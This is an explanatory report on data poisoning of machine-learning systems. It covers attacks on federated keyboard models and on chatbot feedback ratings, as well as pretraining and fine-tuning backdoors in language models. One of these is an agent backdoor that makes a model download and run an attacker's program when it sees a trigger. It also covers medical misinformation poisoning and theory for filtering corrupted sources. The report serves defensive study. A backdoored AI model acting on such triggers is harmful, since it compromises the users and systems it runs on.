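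*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared rules for combining model updates, using a standard set of small pictures divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated devices. Accuracy was 86.6% with either the plain mean or a cap on update length, and 84.2% with the median. It was 46.9% with Krum, a stricter rule that keeps only the update closest to the others. The 2.4-point difference between the mean and the median is an average, and the loss could be much larger for people whose data is unusual.

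### Secure aggregation hides the faulty phone

To compute a median or apply a cap, the server has to read each phone's update, and an update can reveal what the owner typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's next-word model with high accuracy, and could often reconstruct whole sentences.

Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual one. In a simple version, two phones share a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. If both updates are 1 and the secret number is 57, the server receives 58 and −56, which still add up to 2. With more phones, each pair shares its own secret number.

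In the example with 100 phones, the server would receive 100 meaningless numbers and learn only that they add up to −901. It couldn't compute the median or tell which phone had sent −1,000. The app could cap each update before hiding it, but a hacked phone can skip that step. Some systems therefore require a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within the allowed range without revealing anything else about it. The proof would stop the −1,000, but a dishonest phone could still send a number within the range, such as −2.

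Google's sealed hardware is another option, because the program inside it can read each phone's data and limit its influence before releasing a model. Since the server does the training, a hacked phone can submit false typing data but can't send an arbitrary model update. The program could also look for suspicious patterns, such as the same rare phrase on thousands of phones, though Daly and colleagues don't describe such a check.

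However, Gascón and Raykova (2026) acknowledge in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find ways to extract information from sealed hardware and will probably find more. For usage statistics, Google therefore combines the hardware with a new form of secure aggregation, so that no server ever holds one person's readable data. This protects phone owners better, but the server again can't inspect any single phone's contribution.

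### Noise that gives dishonest phones more influence

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what a result can reveal about any one person. Gboard's main method adds the noise on the server, so that the model is nearly the same whether or not one user's data is included. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes a system that adds noise on the phone before anything leaves it, so the phone's owner doesn't have to trust Apple's servers.

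Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that noise added on the phone gives dishonest participants more influence. Suppose each phone answers a question with 1 for yes or −1 for no. To protect its owner's privacy, it sends the true answer with probability (1 + ε) / 2 and the opposite answer otherwise. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the phone sends the true answer only 55% of the time.

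On average, the noise shrinks an honest answer to a tenth of its true value, so the server compensates by multiplying every message by 10, or 1/ε, including messages from phones that skip the noise. If a share α of the phones send 1 instead of −1, the estimate rises by 2α/ε. With α at 0.1%, the increase is 0.02, compared with 0.002 without noise.

Dishonest phones can do more damage when there are more possible answers. When the server estimates how often people type each of d words, they can distort the result roughly √d/ε times as much as they could by only lying about their own words. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, the factor is about 100, so around 1% of the phones could make the result useless. Any system in which each phone adds its own noise and sends a single message has this weakness, though some designs are much worse. Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that phones run the noise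 software, or using cryptography to get the accuracy of centrally added noise.

Apple designed its emoji polls so that a term becomes visible only if hundreds of people use it. This protects people who type something unique, but a group of hacked phones could in principle make an invented term look popular. In its description, Apple doesn't explain how it would detect such phones.

| System | What leaves the phone | What the company can see of one phone | What a hacked phone can falsify |
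|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, training on the phone with secure aggregation | A hidden update | Only its effect on the sum | Any number in the update, unless something enforces a limit |
| Gboard, sealed hardware | Encrypted typing data | Nothing readable, if the hardware is secure | The typing data |
| Apple's polls | A noisy answer | A noisy answer without the owner's identity | The answer and the noise |

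### How much harm a few hacked phones can do

Researchers disagree about whether these attacks threaten real keyboards. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, criticised earlier studies for assuming that attackers control up to a quarter of all devices. For an app with a billion installations, that would be up to 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or hijack the phones, evade security software and keep up with changes to the app, and could make money more easily by using that access to steal passwords.

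They considered smaller shares realistic. An attacker might put false data on up to 0.1% of phones, but could take over the software and falsify the model updates on only about 0.01%. The table shows the models' accuracy when the server used a plain average of the updates.

| Training data | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
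| Small pictures | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Two of the losses in the last column are nine or ten points, a lot for a method the paper calls highly robust. The paper is also inconsistent, since its results section puts the handwriting loss at about two points. With a cap on update length, accuracy fell by less than one point at these shares of hacked devices, and in most tests even when 1% of devices were hacked. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against false data.

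The researchers say the plain average resists attack because most rounds include no hacked device. But they simulated rounds of only 25 to 50 devices. With 50 devices and α at 0.01%, about one round in 200 includes a hacked device. With 6,500 phones, as in Gboard, almost half would. The result for the plain average is therefore weak evidence about Gboard. The result for the cap is more relevant, because Gboard's form of differential privacy requires a limit on each phone's influence.

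The harm may also not show up in average accuracy. Suppose an attacker wants the keyboard to suggest a fraudulent web address after the name of a small bank. If the name comes up in one of every 100,000 predictions, getting every one wrong lowers average accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. Few other users' phones contain the bank's name, so few of their updates would correct the change. A cap on the size of each update slows the attacker, but many small updates in the same direction can still add up.

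Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study only attacks that lower accuracy in general, so their results don't settle this question. Others had already argued about it in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) and a reply a year later, *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) then reported that attackers can plant backdoors more effectively if they anticipate other users' updates. Both sides may be right, since a keyboard can resist general damage and still learn one false suggestion.

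### Estimating α from a real botnet

Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked Android devices, gives an idea of how many phones one group could control. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that it had infected more than two million devices. If all of them were phones running Gboard, α would be 2 million out of 1 billion, or 0.2%. That is twice the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for false data and 20 times their share for false updates. A training round of 6,500 phones would then include about 13 hacked ones.

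But most of the infected devices were unofficial Android TV boxes, on which people type little. If one in 20 was a phone with Gboard, the botnet would include 100,000 such phones and α would be 0.01%. Gboard probably has far more than a billion users, and Google's check for genuine devices should exclude some hacked devices. For Gboard as a whole, α is therefore plausibly 0.01% or less, close to what Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed.

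The share of compromised phones, α, can be higher for a single language because Google trains a separate model for each one. Cybersecurity News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Hijacked 1.8 Million Android Devices Worldwide* reports that 14.63% of the infected devices, or about 263,000, are in Brazil. If one in 20 of these were a phone with Gboard, and the Brazilian model drew on 50 million phones, α would be about 0.026%.

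According to The Hacker News (2026), the botnet's operators make money by installing apps, selling access to the devices' internet connections and renting out the botnet for attacks that overload websites. They don't seem to be interested in keyboards, which supports the argument that criminals have more profitable uses for hacked devices. A government that wanted to spread a false claim might decide differently.

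### Conversations and consent

Chat apps can supply whole conversations, and Apple recently changed its policy on using them. In an earlier description of its models, Apple said it did not train them on private data or users' interactions. In September 2026, it introduced a setting that lets people contribute such data (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). The two choices on the setup screen are "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now" (Tsai, 2026, *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*).

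Apple gets users' consent before training its models on their audio and text from Siri, dictation and the Translate app, or on their conversations in the new Siri app, according to iphone-ticker.de's *Apple: KI-Training jetzt doch mit persönlichen Nutzerdaten*. The models will therefore learn from people who are comfortable sharing their conversations, who may ask about different things than other users do.

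Some developers also train on users' ratings. Users of Meta AI can press on an answer to add a "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta used these reactions to train a reward model, which scores answers so that the chatbot can learn to give better ones. The team did little filtering and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing new biases. Meta combined this reward model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

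Honest ratings have biases too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They rarely give one to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured flattery and long answers. The developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank possible answers.

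A user may also reward an answer because it is harmful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which someone praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. But discarding all feedback would lose useful information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that users notice problems that a language model judge misses.

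### How few ratings can shift a model

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether someone with an ordinary account could teach a chatbot falsehoods through ratings alone. Such a user can ask questions that sometimes produce a false statement and give a thumbs-up whenever it appears, but can't write the chatbot's answers. They simulated this with open models of about 7 billion parameters, mixing the malicious ratings with ordinary ones.

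In one test, 200 of 2,000 training examples promoted false claims about an invented animal. Before training, the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 5% of the time, and after training it did so 65% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Adding honest ratings helped little. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happened because the malicious examples all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't counteract the shift.

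The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, 200 malicious examples out of 2,000 weren't enough. In a preliminary test with 5,000 out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote. With 200 malicious examples out of 2,000, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions, probably because it could already write code with that setting and the examples only had to make it do so more often.

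The tests show why a developer should limit how many ratings it accepts from each person. If it used at most five per account, 200 malicious ratings would require 40 accounts. One person could open that many, but the developer could look for new accounts that praise similar answers. The tests used small models and no commercial safeguards, so they don't show how many ratings it would take to change a major chatbot.

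Limiting each person's influence can conflict with privacy, as it does when keyboards use secure aggregation. Apple labels each shared conversation with a random device number that changes several times an hour. This makes it harder to trace a conversation to its owner, but one phone could appear as dozens in a day. To enforce a limit, Apple would have to count contributions on the phone itself or find another way to recognise repeated contributions from the same person.

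## How many corrupted documents it takes to change a model

In tests by Hillel and colleagues, 100 malicious ratings changed a model even among 10,000 ordinary ones. Pretraining uses far more clean data, often hundreds of billions of tokens. A few hundred bad documents may still affect the model, though they would barely change an average over that much data. If one hospital in 10,000 had thermometers that read a degree too high, the pooled average temperature would be off by only 0.0001 degrees.

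Researchers long assumed that corruption in language models is diluted in the same way, and measured attacks by the share of the data the attacker controls. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. If an attack's success depends on this share, attackers need more documents as the corpus grows, and the largest models are the safest. But if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus offers no protection and gives attackers more places to plant text.

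### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared the two possibilities by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

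The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and continued with the trigger and random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the perplexity of the model's text was more than 50 points higher with the trigger than without it. A perplexity of 50 means each token is as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones.

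The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the largest corpus, which had 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of each corpus.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
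|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The share of poisoned documents fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor worked about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. Another is that the trigger doesn't occur in clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model no examples of the trigger followed by anything but gibberish.

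Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack required more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step.

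Number also mattered more than share in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones this took. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

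success rate ≈ (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The formula predicts that raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the β needed for a given success rate by only about five. However, its prediction of 32 to 37 for 80% success is below the measured range, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, had a larger effect than n. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

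The figure of 250 documents applies only to the one simple, easily noticed behaviour the researchers tested. They left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, and their largest corpus was about an eighth of the 2 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023.

### What later training removes

The training developers do after pretraining can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find. In the Llama tests, long fine-tuning on clean data after the poisoned examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

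The researchers also imitated safety training by giving the poisoned models examples of German questions answered in English. About 100 examples reduced the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated Pythia's. But these examples directly opposed the habit of answering in German, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose the right examples so easily.

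Earlier results on whether backdoors survive later training were mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and Rando's team found in 2024 that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived, while those that made it give harmful answers mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted theirs after pretraining.

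Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour across a full sequence of training stages. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur in an ordinary request. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

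| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the increase comes from model size, not additional poison. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single try. A rate of 10.5% could mean as few as 0.35% of individual attempts succeeded, though an agent that handles thousands of requests gives an attacker many attempts.

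Testing the models right after pretraining would have revealed little, because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor emerged when they learned that format from clean examples. Two later training stages, one based on people's preferences and one on rewards for completed tasks, barely weakened it.

The attack worked much less well when Hu and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter test with the rare string and fewer poisoned documents, training one model for each amount. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the agent issued the command on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents are ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, so getting an agent to issue the command seems to take far more poisoned documents. The corpus stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents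 fell together, and these runs can't show which caused the drop.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did separate the two in *SilentCall*, a study of 161 fine-tuning runs that trained an agent to make a hidden harmful tool call. They found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the agent learned the backdoor, and that it never did with fewer than 750.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

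Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael to name a bird, each answered with an obsolete 19th-century name. When they then asked the model general questions as Michael, it answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with modern bird names, raised the rate to 71.9%. The rate stayed low for users with other names.

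A simple equation explains how this could happen. Let a be how much of the old-fashioned style the model links to naming birds, and b how much it links to Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so these examples require only that a + b = 1. A model that puts most of the weight on a will sound old-fashioned only when it names birds. The clean examples involve birds without Michael and aren't written in the old-fashioned style, so they require a = 0. That leaves b = 1, and the model now uses the style whenever Michael asks about anything.

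This happened only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. General instruction data had no such effect on its own, so extra web pages don't necessarily strengthen a backdoor. Clean examples also couldn't make up for too few poisoned ones. In a test on another model, 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size produced the style only 7.7% of the time. A supplier's dataset may look harmless when developers test it alone but create a backdoor once they mix it with their own data.

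### False beliefs compete with true statements

Unlike a backdoor, a false belief is usually contradicted by true statements elsewhere in the corpus. Suppose 250 pages give the wrong date for a battle. If 750 others give the right date, a quarter of the pages are wrong. If 250,000 others do, only about 0.1% are wrong. Both cases have the same number of wrong pages, but the second gives a model much stronger evidence for the right date.

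Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5% to 9% of questions. This rose to 27% to 33% of questions when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The number of false statements rose along with their share, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of number and share either.

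*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides better evidence that true statements compete with false ones. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. Training on true statements restored the correct answers.

But direct questions don't show everything that false statements change. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models answer yes-or-no questions in a game, where a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after the same training with true ones. With Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the rule picked the right city in 88.1% of games after training on true statements and 61.7%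 after training on false ones, and most of the additional mistakes were cities that the false statements had not named. Correcting the facts did not fully restore performance in the game.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on data that included 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. Although most of the prompts about the fires didn't mention arson, 15 of the model's 36 answers contained claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

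Like the Llama 2 experiment with state news, these tests added the text after the main pretraining, so they probably overstate its effect.

Corruption without a particular target also seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed corrupted tokens into pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

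Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. A standard smooth model of training would predict that a is 2, so halving the share would cut the harm to a quarter. The measured values of a were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Still, for a fixed number of corrupted tokens, a larger corpus means a smaller ε and less of this kind of harm.

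### Medical falsehoods in 0.001% of the data

Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at New York University tested how false medical claims in training data affect models, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile, an open corpus, referred to these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, replaced part of the Pile with them and trained models on the result.

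The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on chosen topics in one field with corrupted text. The models made more false claims about those topics and also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects. The researchers then reduced the corrupted text to 0.001% of all training data. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers still contained false information. Models trained on ordinary data also make medical errors, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the corrupted text changed the answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%.

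A small share of the corpus can be a much larger share of the text on one topic. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would appear in about 0.075% of the documents. False articles that made up 0.001% of the corpus and all covered one topic would then be about 1.3% of the text on it. The result therefore fits the idea that false statements compete with true ones, and topics with little coverage are probably easier to distort.

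Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on the largest Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate. This assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay at 0.001%. If a fixed number of articles is enough, as with the gibberish backdoor, the attack would be even cheaper, but they didn't test that.

The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on five standard medical tests, and neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt solved the problem. Other studies also found that poisoning barely changed scores on general tests. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. One of Tian and Rizoiu's models scored only 0.31 points lower on a broad exam of 14,042 questions after training on false capitals than after training on true ones. Such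 tests contain few questions about the altered facts and no triggers.

As a remedy, the New York team proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the database supports the claimed connection. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues give its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, as 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about 80% of what the program flagged was harmful. The check works on any model and doesn't need access to the training data. But it depends on an up-to-date database, and it can't judge advice that is harmful because it omits something important.

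### Pages that count more than once

The number of corrupted documents in a corpus can differ from the number of times a model trains on them, because developers repeat sources they trust. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model trained on its copy of Wikipedia about 3.4 times but on only about 44% of its filtered Common Crawl text. On average, it therefore trained on a bad Wikipedia page nearly eight times as often (3.4 / 0.44) as on a bad Common Crawl page.

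GPT-3 would have trained on about 110 of 250 poisoned documents if they had been ordinary pages in that Common Crawl text. If they had been Wikipedia articles, it would have trained on each one about 3.4 times on average, or about 850 times in total across the 250. These figures can't be compared directly with the thresholds that Souly and colleagues found, because a model may learn less from repeats of one document than from several different ones.

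Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This reduces average corruption as long as the trusted source has a lower rate of it, but it also gives attackers more reason to target that source. With GPT-3's weights, an attacker would have done better to get a page into Wikipedia's snapshot than into the Common Crawl text, unless doing so was nearly eight times as hard. A developer who repeats a source should therefore check it more carefully than the rest of the corpus.

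Developers of newer models also repeat individual pages that a program rates highly, up to seven times in Olmo 3. An attacker could therefore get a corrupted page repeated by writing it well, without access to a trusted website. Many developers also give selected high-quality text more weight near the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this affects a backdoor.

### Whether such attacks are practical

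He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that studies of poisoning often assume too much about what attackers can do. They say attackers rarely have access to the data, since companies keep much of it private and clean what they collect from the web. Even if poisoned text gets through, later stages of training, which the attacker doesn't control, may overwrite its effect.

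The argument about access is strongest for the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, because developers usually write or select these themselves. It is weaker for web data, because strangers can plant comments and replace images that a curator has already checked.

Souly and Hu's teams put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so their experiments understate how much cleaning would hinder an attacker. A quality filter might well remove pages that end in random tokens. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents would be harder to catch because they were ordinary prose that stated the planted rule as a fact. With the company name as the trigger, these documents produced the 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations, which a filter for stray chat transcripts would have removed.

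Later training does not always remove the effect. The mild brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly disappeared after instruction tuning, and the German backdoor faded when researchers trained against it. But the agent backdoor survived three stages of clean training, even though the attackers in that test did not know what format those stages would use.

The number of documents may be the larger obstacle. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to comment on about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500 documents into a corpus. Getting in the 500,000 documents used for the strongest agent results would take about 370 million pages, which even an automated campaign is unlikely to reach. Someone who owns many websites could publish far more. The Pravda network, for example, publishes millions of articles.

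Attackers may also have easier options. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for systems that search documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in what they read are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. Such an attack works as soon as the system opens a page containing the instructions. A backdoor from pretraining takes much longer to reach users, but it then stays in every copy of the model, even after the poisoned page is gone.

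## What a learner loses when it merges its sources

In the experiments that planted a backdoor with 250 documents, the researchers scattered the documents through an undivided corpus. A trainer who knew that all 250 came from the same website could have compared that website with others. Merging the sources into a single dataset removes this option. Konstantinov and colleagues proved how much losing it can harm a learner facing the worst possible attacker.

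Suppose ten hospitals supply records to train a diagnostic model, and an attacker falsifies all the records from one of them. If the trainer merges all the records, the attacker can choose the false ones so that no training method can reliably get below a certain error rate. Collecting more records from all ten hospitals doesn't lower this limit, because the number of false records grows too.

If the trainer keeps each hospital's records separate, it can see that nine hospitals agree and one doesn't. As each hospital supplies more records, a false dataset becomes easier to spot, and the harm it can do shrinks towards zero. This works as long as fewer than half of the hospitals are corrupted and the honest ones have the same kinds of patients. The attacker controls the same records whether or not the trainer merges them, so the benefit comes entirely from knowing which hospital supplied each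 record.

### How false records cancel true ones

Konstantinov and colleagues cite two older theorems that set limits for a single dataset in which a share α of the records is corrupted. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an attacker can alter each record with probability α, no method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), which is 11% when α is 0.1. Bshouty and colleagues showed in 2002 that the limit is 2α, or 20%, if the attacker can inspect the whole dataset before choosing which records to change.

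An attacker who controls one hospital is weaker, because they cannot change the other nine hospitals' records. A learner that merges the records still faces a limit on its accuracy, which can be proved with only two kinds of patient. Suppose 5.6% of patients have a rare mark on their X-ray, and everyone with the mark is ill. If each hospital supplies 1,000 records, the nine honest ones have about 500 patients with the mark, all labelled ill. The attacker puts 500 patients with the mark into the tenth hospital's records and labels them healthy.

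The merged dataset now contains 500 of each. It would be identical if the mark had meant "healthy" and the attacker had labelled its copies ill. The trainer can only guess what the mark means, and if the guess is wrong, the model misdiagnoses 5.6% of all patients.

In the general theorem, α is the share of corrupted sources. For any method that merges first, there is a kind of data and an attack for which the error exceeds

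α / (8(1 − α))

with a probability of more than 1/20. For α = 0.1 this is 1.4%, a quarter of the error in the example, because the proof has to allow for luck. The number of records does not appear in the formula.

The same attack is obvious if the learner keeps each hospital's data separate. Each honest hospital has about 56 patients with the mark, all ill, while the tenth has 500, all healthy.

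### How the filter works

Konstantinov and colleagues filter the sources before training. For every pair of sources, they look for the model whose error rates on the two differ most. They call this largest difference the discrepancy:

d(i, j) = max over h of |R_i(h) − R_j(h)|

Here h is any model the trainer could end up with, and R_i(h) is its average error on the records from source i. If the discrepancy between two sources is small, it hardly matters which one the trainer uses. The filter keeps a source if its discrepancy with at least half of the other sources is below a threshold. The trainer then merges the records from the sources that passed and trains as usual, without needing to know α.

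The threshold has to allow for chance. If a model misdiagnoses 10% of patients, its measured error rates at two honest hospitals with 10,000 records each will typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points. At a hospital that has flipped a tenth of its labels, the same model's error rate would be 18%, far more than chance would explain. Flipping one label in 200 would raise the error rate by only about 0.4 points and might go undetected, but so few wrong labels do little harm. The real threshold is larger than 0.4 points because it has to hold for every possible model at once.

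The proof that this works has two steps. Honest sources are in the majority and differ from each other only by chance, so with high probability all of them pass. A corrupted source passes only if it is close to at least half of the others, at least one of which must be honest. Its error rates can then be off by no more than about three times the chance error of one source, so training on it does limited damage.

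The method is much easier to prove things about than to run. Searching every possible model for the largest difference is usually infeasible, so a trainer would have to approximate the search. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 4,950 for one hundred hospitals to about 500 billion for a million phones.

### Error rates for hospitals and phones

For many common types of model, chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The filter then keeps the extra error, compared with the best model of that type, to roughly

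1/√(km) + α/√m

where k is the number of honest sources and m the number of records from each source. The first term is the chance error in all the honest data together. The second is the harm that corrupted sources can do while passing as honest. The table gives both terms for α = 0.1.

| | 100 hospitals, 10,000 records each | 1 million phones, 50 records each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√(km) | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
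| α/√m | 0.0010 | 0.0141 |
| Total | about 0.002 | about 0.014 |
| One honest source alone, 1/√m | 0.01 | 0.14 |

An honest hospital therefore gains by joining the pool, even if a tenth of its partners are malicious. For the phones, nearly all the error comes from the second term. Increasing the number of phones to a billion would leave that term at 0.014, but collecting 2,500 records from each phone would reduce it to about 0.002. With so few records per phone, the result is no better than the 1.4% limit for merged data, so the theory doesn't show that keeping each phone's data separate helps.

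These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal. With them, at 95% confidence, the guarantee is about 0.05 for the hospitals together and 0.08 for one hospital alone. A further term for the model's complexity would raise both. For the phones, the second term alone becomes 0.77, which is almost no guarantee, since an error rate can't exceed 1. The formula shows what changes when sources or records are added, but it doesn't predict a real model's accuracy.

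The table's figures also apply only when the attacker controls a fixed set of hospitals. If the attacker can see all the data before choosing which hospitals to corrupt, α in the second term becomes the fourth root of α, and the total for the hospitals rises to about 0.007. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove this increase.

Some harm is unavoidable even when a learner keeps its sources separate. A third theorem shows that, for some data and some attack, any method's error exceeds α/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20. This bound doesn't depend on the number of sources, so adding more while α stays the same doesn't lower it.

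Suppose an attacker controls ten of 100 hospitals, each hospital has 1,000 records, and one patient in 20,000 has a certain mark. Four or five of the honest hospitals will have such a patient. For each of them, the attacker gives one of its own hospitals a copy of the dataset with the marked patient's label flipped, so equal numbers of hospitals support each diagnosis.

With 1,000 hospitals, about 45 honest ones would have a case, but the attacker would control 100 and could still match them. If the original 100 hospitals instead supplied 10,000 records each, about 35 honest ones would have a case, and the attacker's ten hospitals could not match them.

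At 10,000 records per hospital, this unavoidable error is about one in a million, far below the filter's error of α/√m. Better methods might close part of the gap. For some problems, such as estimating an average, other researchers have proved that an error of about α/√m can't be avoided.

All these theorems are about average error, so they offer little protection against a backdoor. An attacker who changes 1% of a source's records changes any model's average error on that source by at most one percentage point, so the source may well pass the filter.

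### When honest sources differ

The theorems assume that all honest sources draw their records from the same population, but real hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and labelling rules. More records then make the filter worse, because its threshold shrinks as m grows, until it is smaller than even small honest differences. If every hospital's patients are a little different, the filter eventually rejects every hospital. The trainer can keep the threshold high, but a corrupted hospital can then deviate up to that threshold without being noticed.

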